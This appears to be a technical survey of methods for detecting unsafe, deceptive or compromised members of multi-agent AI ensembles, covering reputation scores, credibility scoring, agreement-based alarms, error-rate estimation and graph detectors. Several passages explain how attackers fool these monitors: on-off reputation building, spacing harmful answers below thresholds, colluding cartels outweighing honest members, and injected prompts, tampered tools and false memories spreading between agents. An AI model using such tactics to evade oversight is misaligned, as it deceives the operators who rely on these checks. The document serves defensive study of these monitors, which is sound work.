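If the evaluator gives the wrong verdict with probability e, the expected difference between two members' scores shrinks to 1 − 2e times its error-free value. When unsafe outputs are rare, the operator then needs many more verdicts to tell members apart. Suppose a safe member produces an unsafe output 0.1% of the time and an unsafe member 1% of the time. With a perfect evaluator, the operator needs about 540 verdicts on each before the expected gap is twice its standard error. With an evaluator that is wrong 5% of the time, the operator needs about 6,300 on each.

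Larger differences show up much sooner. Jia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenCLAW-Nexus*, used a version of Beta reputation in federated learning, where many computers train one model together. A fifth of the computers were unreliable and failed 40% of the time. After about 50 rounds, the reliable ones scored above 0.85 and the unreliable ones below 0.40. The score estimates a success rate, so a computer that fails 40% of the time should score near 0.6. The evaluators presumably also marked down work other than the planted failures. The task was image classification with a public set of labelled test images, and Jia and colleagues say open-ended tasks would need another way of reaching verdicts.

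### Sharing one verdict among a team

When agents discuss a question before answering, often only the team's final answer receives feedback. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh, 2025) divides the credit or blame for that answer among the agents. Each agent has a credibility score, which starts at 0.5. For each query, the system works as follows.

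1. The agents draft answers, may exchange messages, and submit their final versions.
2. A coordinator combines the answers and gives more weight to agents with higher credibility. It can be a language model that sees the scores. It can also be a formula that averages numerical representations of the answers and picks the answer closest to the average.
3. The combined answer receives a reward between −1 and 1.
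4. Each agent receives a contribution score for its part in the result.
5. The system updates each agent's credibility.

The update rule is:

new credibility = old credibility × (1 + η × contribution × reward)

Here η is the learning rate. If η is 0.2 and an answer gets a reward of −1, an agent with a credibility of 0.5 and a contribution of 0.6 falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.44. A teammate with the same credibility but a contribution of 0.1 falls to 0.49. Ten such failures in a row would reduce the first agent's credibility from 0.5 to 0.14. This is close to the weighted majority update, except that the penalty depends on the agent's share in the team's failure and not on its own answer.

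When agents don't communicate and a formula combines their answers, Ebrahimi and colleagues measure each agent's contribution with the Shapley value from game theory. This is the average change in the team's reward when the agent joins, over every order in which the team could assemble. Computing it requires the reward for every subteam, which means 32 subsets for five agents and 1,024 for ten. When agents communicate, computing it would also require each subteam to hold its own discussion, so a judge model reads the messages and estimates the contributions instead.

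The signs in the Shapley version are worth checking before implementing it, because the printed update can raise the credibility of agents that answered wrongly. Suppose one honest agent and two adversaries vote, and the adversaries give the same wrong answer. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1, and a tie or no answer 0. The honest agent's Shapley value is then 2/3, and each adversary's is −5/6. The team's reward is −1, so with η = 0.2 the printed update lowers the honest agent's credibility from 0.5 to 0.43 and raises each adversary's to 0.58. This happens because the update multiplies the Shapley value by the reward, which the Shapley value already includes. Without that multiplication, the honest agent's credibility rises to 0.57 and each adversary's falls to 0.42. Adversaries did lose credibility in the experiments, so the code presumably differs from the printed update.

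The two worked examples with a judge model in the same paper's appendix don't follow the printed rule either. They closely match a rule with η = 0.1 that first subtracts the average contribution, which is 0.2 for a team of five. Under that rule, an agent that contributed less than average gains credibility when the team fails and loses credibility when the team succeeds, even if the agent is safe. In one example, the team's final answer was wrong, and one agent had given that answer throughout. The judge assigned it exactly the average contribution, so it kept its credibility of 0.51, the highest in the team.

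### An adversarial majority and a trusted judge

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested teams of two faithful agents and three adversaries prompted to introduce subtle errors. The agents ran on small open models, and the stronger GPT-4o mini was the judge. Credibility scores raised accuracy in most settings compared with the same coordinator without them. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, teams of Qwen2.5 agents went from 65% to 75.5%. But Mistral agents arranged in a chain did 7 points worse with credibility scores on open research questions.

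These adversaries were fairly weak. A plain majority vote beat credibility scoring on GSM8K, even though three of the five voters were adversaries. Ebrahimi and colleagues explain that the adversaries sometimes switched to the correct answer during the discussion, either as a strategy or because the faithful agents persuaded them. In another test, accuracy on multiple-choice mathematics questions stayed near 31% whether the team had one adversary or four. That stability is not very impressive, because random guessing among four options gives 25%.

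Tolerating an adversarial majority depends on an accurate judge, just as the halving algorithm depends on true verdicts. When Llama 3.2, a much smaller model, replaced GPT-4o mini as the judge, the accuracy of the Qwen2.5 teams on GSM8K fell by 54%. The small judge sometimes returned only two contribution scores for a team of five. GPT-4o mini also failed as a judge on a programming benchmark, where it often gave the full reward to code that didn't work, even though it had a reference solution and test functions. On a sample of 50 problems, the teams with credibility scores solved 12% to 16%, while a single agent solved 32%.

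Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge the objection that a judge good enough to fix this could answer the questions itself. The objection is weaker where checking an answer is much easier than producing one, as with code that has thorough tests. But in that case the operator could test each agent's answer separately and would not need to divide a shared reward. The judge also has to be honest, since a malicious one could directly lower a safe agent's credibility.

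### Behaving well before an attack

All of these scores predict future behavior from past behavior, and a Byzantine member can exploit that. In an on-off attack, a member behaves well until it has a good reputation, then misbehaves, and may return to good behavior before its score falls too far. Jøsang and Ismail mention an early case in which three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings by making honest sales and rating each other favorably.

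ElSalamouny and colleagues (2009) point out that the basic Beta model assumes a fixed probability of good conduct. The model therefore reacts slowly when a member's conduct changes. After 50 good verdicts, a member's score is 0.98. Five bad verdicts in a row lower it only to 0.89, and it doesn't fall below 0.5 until the 51st.

To remedy this, Jøsang and Ismail multiply the old totals of good and bad verdicts by a forgetting factor between 0 and 1 before adding each new verdict. With a factor of 0.9, the same 50 good and five bad verdicts give a score of 0.57, and seven bad verdicts instead of five are enough to bring it below 0.5. The drawback is that the score now depends on the order of the verdicts, as the table shows for a member with 50 good and five bad ones.

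| When the bad verdicts come | Score without forgetting | Score with a factor of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Evenly spread, with one at the end | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Last | 0.89 | 0.57 |

A safe member whose five bad verdicts happen to come last gets the same 0.57 as an attacker. Forgetting also helps an attacker, since ten good answers after the attack bring its score back to 0.80.

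An attacker also has the advantage of choosing when to misbehave. Suppose an unsafe member gives one harmful answer in every 20, evenly spaced. With a factor of 0.9, its score moves between 0.82 and 0.90. Suppose a safe member also gets bad verdicts 5% of the time, but at random, through its own faults and the evaluator's errors. It will get two bad verdicts in a row about once every 420 queries, and its score will then fall from an average of 0.88 to about 0.72. An operator who excludes members below 0.75 will eventually exclude the safe member but never the attacker.

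Real models probably have bad runs more often than this, because their errors cluster by topic. A safe member that is weak at chemistry may get several bad verdicts close together if a user keeps asking about chemistry. Jia and colleagues keep a separate reputation for each domain, which would help but leaves less evidence for each score. They say they have not analyzed attackers that build a good reputation before misbehaving.

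A forgetting factor also limits how much evidence a score can hold. With a factor of 0.9, that limit is the equivalent of ten recent verdicts, far too few to distinguish a member with 1% unsafe outputs from one with 0.1%. An operator could keep a long-term score to detect rare failures and a short-term score to detect sudden changes.

Research on wireless sensor networks offers other defenses. *On-Off Attacks Mitigation against Trust Systems in Wireless Sensor Networks* counts a node's past misbehavior against its current trust value, which makes trust harder to regain. Chae, DiPippo and Sun (2015), in *Trust management for defending on-off attacks*, instead try to distinguish temporary errors from disguised malicious behavior, so that honest nodes can recover trust. They tested their scheme on simulated sensors, whose faults may differ considerably from a language model's.

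### Checking the current answer as well as the record

A model with a good reputation can do less damage if the system also examines each new answer before counting it. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), designed for debates between agents, both tracks reputations and examines answers. Before combining the answers, it gives each one a quality score based on how well it agrees with the others and on a small language model's (1.5 billion parameters) estimate of how likely it is to be correct. A separate small neural network checks for signs of an attack, such as an instruction to ignore the task or a false claim that everyone already agrees.

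MiniRep then adjusts the weight that the agent has earned from its history:

current weight = historical weight × e^(3 × (quality − median quality) − 8 × risk) × penalties

A flagged answer has a risk of at least 0.9 and an extra penalty factor of 0.01. If its quality is average, its weight falls to less than a hundred-thousandth of the historical value, however good the agent's record is. MiniRep can flag at most 30% of the agents on any task. Zhang and colleagues chose this limit to match the share of malicious agents in their tests, but a real operator wouldn't know that share.

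The system also limits the influence of agents that run on the same model. Three such agents, weighted equally, together count as 1.11 agents, so an attacker gains little from adding more copies. The operator must know which agents share a model, and Zhang and colleagues assume that a registry supplies this information.

The historical weight falls faster than it recovers. MiniRep tracks recent quality with a running average in which a new answer counts for 30% if it is worse than the average and 8% if it is better. If an agent's average is 0.80, one answer of quality 0.20 lowers it to 0.62, and the agent needs nine answers at 0.80 to regain half of the loss. A flag also restricts the agent for three tasks. These rules penalize repeated on-off attacks more heavily, but they also prolong the effect of a safe agent's bad luck.

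### How MiniRep performed under attack

Zhang and colleagues tested teams of ten agents, three of them malicious, with seven kinds of attack.

| Attack | What the malicious agents do |
|---|---|
| Random coordinated | All submit the same randomly chosen wrong answer |
| Optimized coordinated | Search for the wrong answer likely to affect the result most |
| Diverse collusion | Submit different responses that support the same wrong conclusion |
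| On-off | Behave honestly for 30 tasks, then attack on every later one |
| Adaptive | Build a reputation, then let only some of the group attack at a time |
| Arithmetic operator | Change one arithmetic operation in an honest response |
| Boundary value | Change one boundary value or constant in an honest response |

They combined these attacks with four mixes of strong and weak models and four choices of which agents were malicious, giving 112 conditions per dataset, all with the same 100 tasks. The agents answered once without debating, and every method received the same stored answers. The next table compares MiniRep with the best of seven other methods, including majority voting and Beta reputation.

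| Task and measure | No attack: best other method | No attack: MiniRep | Attack: best other method | Attack: MiniRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion labels, exact match | 21.50% | 21.75% | 19.59% | 21.16% |
| Emotion labels, partial credit (F1) | 36.42% | 34.42% | 34.87% | 33.94% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 59.25% | 66.75% | 54.37% | 61.95% |
| Programming (HumanEval Pro) | 79.50% | 77.75% | 77.92% | 78.15% |

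MiniRep's clear advantage is on MATH, but little of it comes from resisting attacks. MiniRep was 7.5 points ahead without attacks, and attacks lowered its score by 4.8 points on average, compared with 0.9 for Beta reputation. The advantage more likely comes from MiniRep's ability to reject bad answers before combining them, whether they come from an attacker or from an honest agent that made a mistake. The other methods got the small model's quality estimates only after combining the answers, as feedback.

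The detector's accuracy supports this explanation. The table gives results for the five attack types Zhang and colleagues used in training. The last column is calculated from their rates, assuming three of the ten answers carry an attack.

| Dataset | Attacked answers flagged | Other answers flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion labels | 24.8% | 12.3% | 46% |
| MATH | 34.8% | 9.4% | 61% |
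| HumanEval Pro | 9.1% | 5.0% | 44% |

Flagging answers at random would be right 30% of the time, so the detector does better than chance. But it misses about two thirds of the attacked answers on MATH and nine tenths on HumanEval Pro. The rates were similar for the two attack types left out of training. On MATH, the small language model rated 98% of the attacked answers as low quality, which explains why so few of them influenced the result. It also gave a low rating to 45% of the other answers, many of which may have been wrong. Filtering out low-rated answers therefore improves the ensemble's output, but a low rating is weak evidence about which agent is malicious.

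MiniRep was not the best method at excluding attackers from later tasks either. It selects seven of the ten agents for each answer, so leaving out all three attackers means identifying them perfectly. On MATH, MiniRep's next selection excluded all the agents that had attacked on the previous task 53% of the time, compared with 70% for Beta reputation. On the emotion task, the figures were 19% and 54%. MiniRep did better only on HumanEval Pro, with 74% against 68%.

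Beta reputation did well here without any forgetting factor, probably because the test ranks agents against each other instead of comparing each one with a fixed threshold. An attacker that has given 30 honest answers and received good verdicts on them scores 0.97. If the other agents are right 80% of the time, the attacker falls below them after about seven attacks, but it would take 31 attacks to fall below 0.5.

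This also helps explain the results for on-off attacks in a team of mostly strong models on HumanEval Pro. When the attackers ran on the strongest models, majority voting solved 45% of the problems, Beta reputation 75% and MiniRep 81%. Across the eight on-off and adaptive conditions for this team, MiniRep beat the best of the other methods in five, tied in two and lost in one.

However, these attacks were frequent. The on-off group attacked on all of the last 70 tasks, and the reported percentages imply that the adaptive group attacked on 31 to 49 of them. An agent that gives one harmful answer in 20 would give only three or four over 70 tasks, and a safe agent could easily get that many bad verdicts by mistake.

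## Finding a bad member when nobody can grade the outputs

Reputation scores need an evaluator, and many tasks don't have one. Checking every answer may take too much time or money, or the members may be better at the task than anyone who could check them. The operator then has only the members' answers and can see only where they agree or disagree.

The pattern of agreement and disagreement can be enough to prove that at least one judge falls below a given accuracy. Suppose two judges give yes-or-no verdicts on ten items and disagree on six. Exactly one judge is right on each of those six, which gives six correct verdicts. Both may be right on the other four, which adds at most eight. The judges therefore have at most 14 correct verdicts between them. If each were at least 80% correct, they would have at least 16, so at least one judge is less than 80% correct.

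### The no-knowledge alarm

*A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj, 2024) turns this kind of reasoning into a general procedure. The operator sets an accuracy requirement, for example that each member must be right on more than half of the questions whose true answer is yes and more than half of those whose true answer is no.

1. Assume that a certain number of the true answers are yes.
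2. For each member, work out how many correct answers it could have, given how often it said yes.
3. Check whether all members could meet the requirement at once.
4. Repeat this for every possible number of true yes answers, and raise the alarm if the members fail the check every time.

Suppose one member answers yes to 75 of 100 questions and another to 20. The first can meet the requirement only if more than 50 of the true answers are yes, and the second only if fewer than 40 are. These conditions can't both be true, so the alarm goes off. If the first member had answered yes 60 times, both could meet the requirement with an answer key containing 30 yeses, and the alarm would not go off. With two members and this requirement, the alarm goes off only when their counts of yes answers differ by at least about half the number of questions.

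This version compares only totals, so it misses two judges that say yes equally often but never on the same item. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, points out that comparing answers item by item would catch such a pair. The paper also extends the alarm to questions with more than two possible answers. Its example uses 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which graders pick the better of two models' replies or declare a tie. The two graders were GPT-4 and the majority view of the benchmark's creators. Votes by human experts supplied an answer key, which the alarm did not use.

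| | GPT-4 | Benchmark's authors |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts given (A, B, tie) | 5, 10, 10 | 4, 18, 3 |
| Right when experts preferred A | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Right when experts preferred B | 9 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| Right when experts saw a tie | 4 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| Right overall | 14 of 25 | 15 of 25 |

The paper's prose attributes each grader's results to the other, but the verdict totals confirm the assignment in this table.

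Corrada-Emmanuel reports that the alarm goes off when the requirement is more than 50% on every label. The published counts don't support this, because they are compatible with an answer key of 4 As, 16 Bs and 5 ties. Under that key, GPT-4 would be right on 75%, 62.5% and 100% of the three labels, and the authors on 100%, 100% and 60%. A correct implementation should therefore not go off, even though both graders in fact failed the requirement. The counts do prove the weaker result that the graders can't both have reached 84% overall. They disagreed on nine of the 25 comparisons, so they had at most 41 correct verdicts between them, and 84% each would take 42.

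They actually had 29. Much of the difference comes from errors they shared. The counts imply that the two graders agreed on 16 comparisons and were both wrong on five of them. The alarm can't detect shared errors. If every member gives the same wrong answers, it doesn't go off, however strict the requirement is.

The alarm also never identifies which member is bad. In the ten-item example, either judge could be below 80%, and in general the member that fails can change with the assumed answer key. With more members, an operator can narrow this down by assuming a limit on how many are bad. Suppose there are four members, and the alarm goes off for every pair that includes the fourth. Then either the fourth is bad or all three others are. If the operator assumes that at most two members are bad, the fourth must be one of them.

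### Members that contradict themselves

Asking related questions can reveal errors that go unnoticed when models agree. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) pairs each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both, they must share an error, so counting these cases gives a minimum rate of shared error without an answer key.

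A contradiction does identify a specific member, because the same model gave both answers. However, this method misses any model that consistently accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. In tests of open models, after a correction for their tendency to say yes, contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models both accepted. Training a model to answer such pairs consistently reduces its contradictions, whether or not it also reduces its errors. A deliberate attacker would presumably give consistent answers too.

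### Estimating error rates from votes alone

Stronger assumptions make it possible to estimate each member's accuracy. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, studied errors in patient records where nobody knew the true entry. Their model gives each observer fixed error rates and assumes that observers err independently given the true answer. The algorithm alternates between estimating the true answers and estimating the error rates.

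1. Guess the true answers, usually by majority vote.
2. Estimate each member's error rates by comparing its answers with these guesses.
3. Guess the answers again, giving more weight to the members with lower error rates.
4. Repeat until the estimates stop changing.

For yes-or-no questions, Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, showed that one can rank the members directly from how their votes vary together. The calculation is short if half of the true answers are yes and each member errs equally often on both kinds. Define a member's edge as twice its accuracy minus one, so that a perfect member has an edge of 1 and a guesser 0. If errors are independent, then for any two members:

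2 × agreement rate − 1 = edge of one × edge of the other

Suppose A and B agree on 74% of questions, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%. The products of each pair's edges are then 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives the square of A's edge, 0.64, so A's edge is 0.8 and its accuracy is 90%. The same method, which needs no answer key, gives 80% for B and 60% for C.

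Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 40% would produce the same agreement rates as accuracies of 90%, 80% and 60%, so the method has to assume that most members do better than chance. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies the Dawid–Skene model to language-model judges, chooses the solution that agrees with the majority vote.

The estimates also need many questions. With 600 questions, an agreement rate of 74% has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, so a member that fails once in a thousand questions would not stand out.

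### How shared errors reverse the verdict

If two members' errors are not independent, the calculation still counts their agreement as evidence that they are accurate. The table applies the formula to three cases. In all of them, A is 90% accurate and errs independently of the others.

| Case | Agreement (A–B, A–C, B–C) | True accuracy (A, B, C) | Estimated accuracy (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors independent | 74%, 58%, 56% | 90%, 80%, 60% | 90%, 80%, 60% |
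| B and C are safe but share errors | 74%, 74%, 80% | 90%, 80%, 80% | 81%, 89%, 89% |
| B and C collude | 58%, 58%, 98% | 90%, 60%, 60% | 58%, 99%, 99% |

In the last case, an operator would exclude the one good member and trust the two colluders almost completely. In the middle case, the best member appears to be the worst even though there is no attack.

A small group of colluding members can outweigh a larger group of honest ones. Parisi and colleagues analyze a cartel, a group of members that all follow a secret set of answers. When those answers are unrelated to the truth, their method ignores the cartel if the honest members' squared edges add up to more than the cartel's. A cartel member's edge measures how closely it follows the secret answers. An honest member with 80% accuracy adds 0.36 to the honest total, while a colluder that follows the plan perfectly adds 1 to the cartel's.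 Three such colluders total 3 and eight such honest members total 2.88, so the method would rank the cartel on top, even though it has only 3 of 11 votes and would usually lose a majority vote.

*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) presents an algorithm meant to identify the colluders. Agreement rates among members that fit the Dawid–Skene model follow a simple pattern, which the algorithm uses to sort the members into two groups. To decide which group is honest, the operator must either already trust one member or assume that most members are honest. The theory also requires more honest members than the square of the number of possible answers. This is at least five for yes-or-no questions and 17 for questions with four options, more than most ensembles of language models contain. It also assumes that the adversaries don't see the honest members' answers,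 which is false when agents debate.

A few graded answers may be easier to obtain than a trusted member. In the collusion case, A and B disagree on 42% of questions, and A is right on 86% of those. If someone checked ten of the disputed answers, there is a 99% chance that A would be right on most of them. So an operator who can't grade everything should at least grade a sample of the disagreements before excluding a member.

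### How correlated language models' errors are

The middle case in the table assumes a correlation of 0.375 between the errors of B and C, which is realistic for language models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

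effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

For k = 9 the result is 2.18, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise it above 2.6. The nine models were unanimous on 319 questions and wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

Some of these errors reflect ambiguous questions, because the answer key was the majority opinion of 100 people. But even on the questions where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 votes.

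Kohli also ran the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates the models' error rates, on the panel's votes. It recovered the right answer 70.7% of the time, slightly less often than a plain majority vote (72.0%). On three other sets of questions, it did about as well as the majority vote or slightly better.

Choosing models from different developers reduces the correlation only slightly. In Kohli's tests, the average correlation was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), four GPT and Claude models all got the same six of 46 hard science questions wrong.

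Gorbett and colleagues explain why a lower correlation has so little effect. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is:

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept the same false claim 1% of the time. A correlation of 0.36 between their errors raises this to 4.2%, and reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers it only to 3.3%. These were the average correlations measured within and across model families, respectively, when each model's verdict was read from its activations. The measured share of false claims that both models accepted was 9.8% for pairs within a family and 8.9% for pairs across families. With a different way of reading the activations, the share was 8.4% within families and 8.9% across them.

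A better remedy is to include the correlations in the model. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) adds a term for each pair of judges that captures how strongly they vote together. In one example, three judges vote no, yes and yes. A method given each judge's true error rates, but which assumes the judges are independent, gives yes a probability of 96.8%. The correct probability is 3.8%, because the first and third judges almost always vote alike and hardly ever split in this way when the true answer is yes. The example is artificial, since those two judges are usually wrong, but the approach also worked on real data. With six judges, it was more accurate than a weighted vote at judging whether a text was relevant to a question (90% against 82%), detecting toxic comments (79% against 72%) and checking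 summaries (68% against 61%). It learned from 1,000 to 3,000 ungraded items per task.

These gains are in the accuracy of the answers. A strong link between two members is still ambiguous evidence that either is bad, because both collusion and common training can produce it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports an extreme case. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of questions, and on 99.87% of those they chose the same wrong answer. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. An operator who saw only the votes could easily mistake such a pair for colluders.

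In the same study, the researchers also warn against using the best available model as a substitute answer key. Each model they tried as a judge overrated less accurate models, because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong where its own were wrong. An operator who excluded the lowest-scoring members could therefore lose the best ones.

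### One deceptive agent among seven

*This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) shows how much damage a single deliberately deceptive agent can do in a mixture of agents, and how far comparing outputs without grading them can limit that damage. In a mixture of agents, several models draft replies, other models refine them, and a final model, the aggregator, writes the answer. The version studied had three agents in the first layer, three in the second and one aggregator.

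On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares answers with those of an older GPT-4 model, the mixture won 49.2% of comparisons. Making one second-layer agent argue for the opposite conclusion reduced the win rate to 37.9%, about what the aggregator model achieves alone. On difficult reading questions, one deceptive agent lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 44.3%.

The reading result is the worst case reported. The aggregator did not have the passage, each of the other agents had only part of it, and the deceptive agent did not use the first layer's replies. When the agents had the whole passage, the deceptive agent used those replies and a different model was the aggregator, accuracy fell only from 97.4% to 87.8%. In the worst case, removing the deceptive agent's reply raised accuracy by 45 percentage points, even though its part of the passage was lost too. Correctly identifying the deceptive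 agent would therefore help far more than the lost text would hurt.

Wolf and colleagues tested four defenses that need no grading. Their inspiration was the election of the Doge, the ruler of Venice, which alternated between votes and random draws so that no faction could control the result. The table shows worst-case accuracy on the reading questions.

| Defense | How it works | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
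| None | The aggregator reads all three second-layer replies | 44% |
| Cluster and Prompt | Sort the replies into two groups by meaning and tell the aggregator which is which | 55% |
| Dropout and Vote | Run the aggregator on different subsets of the replies and take the most common answer | 61% |
| Dropout and Cluster | Run it on different subsets, sort the results into two groups and keep the larger one | 80% |
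| Cluster and Filter | Sort the replies into two groups and pass on only the larger one | 82% |

On AlpacaEval, both defenses that keep the larger group restored the win rate to about 50%, the same as without the deceptive agent.

These results probably overstate how well the defenses would work in practice, especially on the reading questions. Wolf and colleagues gave the truthful agents the correct answer and asked them to argue for it, so the honest replies all supported the same answer and the deceptive one stood out. Honest agents that had to find the answer themselves would disagree more often. The tests of the defenses also used only one deceptive agent. If two of the three agents whose replies reach the aggregator were deceptive, they would probably form the larger group, and the filter would remove the honest reply.

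Cluster and Filter is also unsuitable for identifying an unsafe agent. Sorting three different replies into two groups always leaves one alone, so the filter discards a reply on every question, even when all three agents are honest. This may do little harm to a single answer, but an operator who treated each discarded reply as evidence of deception would then accuse a safe agent every time. Counting how often each agent has its reply discarded would be fairer, since this should happen to each of three similar honest agents about a third of the time. An agent whose replies are discarded much more often deserves a closer look, although it may have information that the others lack.

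## Spotting a compromised agent from its messages or internal activations

When the members of an ensemble exchange messages, an operator can study those messages as well as the members' answers, but one compromised agent can also mislead the others. An attacker might compromise an agent by changing its instructions, planting false records in its memory or tampering with the output of a tool it uses. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu et al., 2026) measured how such attacks spread through groups of agents running on GPT-4o mini. In the tool attacks, the share of agents behaving maliciously or incorrectly rose from 37.5% after one round of messages to 67.5% after three.

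### Scoring agents on a graph

Several detectors represent the group as a graph.

1. Make each agent a node, and draw an edge wherever one agent sends messages to another.
2. Turn each agent's text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. Run a graph neural network, which adjusts each agent's numbers using those of its neighbors.
4. Compute a score for each agent, and cut the links of the most suspicious ones.

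G-Safeguard (Shilong Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses supervised learning on dialogues in which every agent is labelled safe or attacker. Someone has to produce those labels, and a new kind of attack may not resemble the labelled ones. BlindGuard (Rui Miao and colleagues, 2025) is an unsupervised method that learns what normal dialogues look like and flags agents that deviate.

*Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes XG-Guard, a later unsupervised detector trained only on dialogues without attacks. XG-Guard averages the representations of all the agents in a dialogue to get the dialogue's theme, then scores each agent by its distance from that theme. To imitate an outlier during training, it pairs an agent with the theme of a different, randomly chosen dialogue. It also scores each token, because an attack may take up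 only a few words of a long message. The token scores show the operator why XG-Guard flagged an agent. In one case they highlighted "find the personal details", although they sometimes highlight punctuation too.

Pan and colleagues tested the three detectors on six sets of attacks, which used injected prompts, tampered tools and false memories. They connected the agents in four ways (a chain, a tree, a star and a random network), giving 24 combinations. The table shows AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen attacker above a randomly chosen safe agent. Guessing would score 50%.

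| Detector | Training data | Range of AUROC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | Dialogues with labelled attackers | 95.1–100% | 98.6% |
| XG-Guard | Dialogues without attacks | 87.1–99.6% | 95.5% |
| BlindGuard | Dialogues without attacks | 56.0–94.2% | 78.2% |

XG-Guard performs almost as well as G-Safeguard without any labelled attacks. However, Pan and colleagues used different training settings for different attack datasets, and it is hard to see how an operator could choose them without having some examples of attacks.

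The tests also gave the detectors the number of attackers, which a real operator wouldn't know. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAIGuard*, describe the usual setup for these detectors as eight agents, three of them attackers. Pan and colleagues had the detectors flag the three agents with the highest scores, which is the right number for that setup. If there were only one attacker, at least two of the three flags would fall on safe agents, and if there were none, all three would.

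Nearly all the published scores are multiples of 1/225, which suggests that Pan and colleagues calculated them from the three flags in each of 60 dialogues rather than from the full ranking of the agents. If so, the averages convert to a precision (the share of flagged agents that were attackers) of about 98% for G-Safeguard, 94% for XG-Guard and 73% for BlindGuard.

Results vary a good deal between research groups. Pan et al. and Shi et al. both tested the detectors on PoisonRAG, a set of false-memory attacks, using GPT-4o mini. The table shows the attacks' average success rate across the four kinds of network.

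| Tests by | No defense | G-Safeguard | BlindGuard | XG-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | 22.3% | 4.5% | 11.4% | 4.3% |
| Shi and colleagues | 51.2% | 39.7% | 39.8% | 39.0% |

In the tests by Pan and colleagues, G-Safeguard and XG-Guard stopped about four fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but in tests by Shi and colleagues the same detectors stopped less than a quarter. Shi and colleagues were promoting a competing method, and they may have measured success differently. Unfamiliarity with the detectors probably doesn't explain the gap, because Miao, BlindGuard's first author, co-wrote both papers. An operator should test a detector on their own system before relying on either set of figures.

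Shi and colleagues point out that if someone alters a message on its way between two safe agents, a detector that scores agents by their messages may wrongly flag the sender. Their method, SAIGuard, checks each message before delivery and has the sender rewrite any that look suspicious.

### Attackers and infected agents

G-Safeguard, BlindGuard and XG-Guard divide agents into safe ones and attackers. Zhou and colleagues add a third category, the infected agent, which the attacker doesn't control directly. An infected agent starts with a good answer and switches to a bad one during the discussion.

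The difference matters for deciding which agents to remove. Suppose agent A is an attacker and persuades agent B of a false claim. The better response is to remove A and correct B, because B may persuade agent C if the operator removes only A, and removing both would deprive the ensemble of a safe agent that was only misled.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether infected agents keep an attack going. They let attackers act for one round, then compared treating only the attackers with treating the infected agents as well. When the infected agents remained untreated, attack success after three rounds was 11% higher for memory attacks and 30% higher for tool attacks.

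The INFA-Guard detector is a supervised graph neural network that estimates the probability that each agent is an attacker and the probability that it is infected. It uses both the agent's latest message and how the agent's messages have changed since the previous round, because an infected agent's messages should shift. INFA-Guard replaces each attacker with a copy of the agent that looks least like an attacker, and uses a language model to rewrite the infected agents' replies.

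INFA-Guard also assumes that every infection has a source nearby. When an agent looks infected but has no flagged neighbor, INFA-Guard clears it if it is more than two links from any flagged attacker and its probability of infection has stopped rising noticeably. Otherwise, INFA-Guard labels the most suspicious neighbor as an attacker or as infected. The published rule sets no minimum level of suspicion for this label.

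This rule could easily blame a safe agent. Zhou and colleagues prove that an infected agent must have a malicious neighbor, but only by assuming that agents never switch from a right answer to a wrong one on their own. Language models sometimes do, because their outputs are partly random. An attacker could also answer correctly in the first round and switch later. It would then look infected rather than malicious, so INFA-Guard would correct its replies but leave it in the group.

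As a defense, INFA-Guard did very well. The table shows attack success after three rounds in random networks of GPT-4o mini agents.

| Attack | No defense | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected prompts (commonsense questions) | 59.3% | 31.7% | 23.3% |
| Tampered tools | 67.5% | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| False memories | 38.3% | 18.0% | 6.1% |

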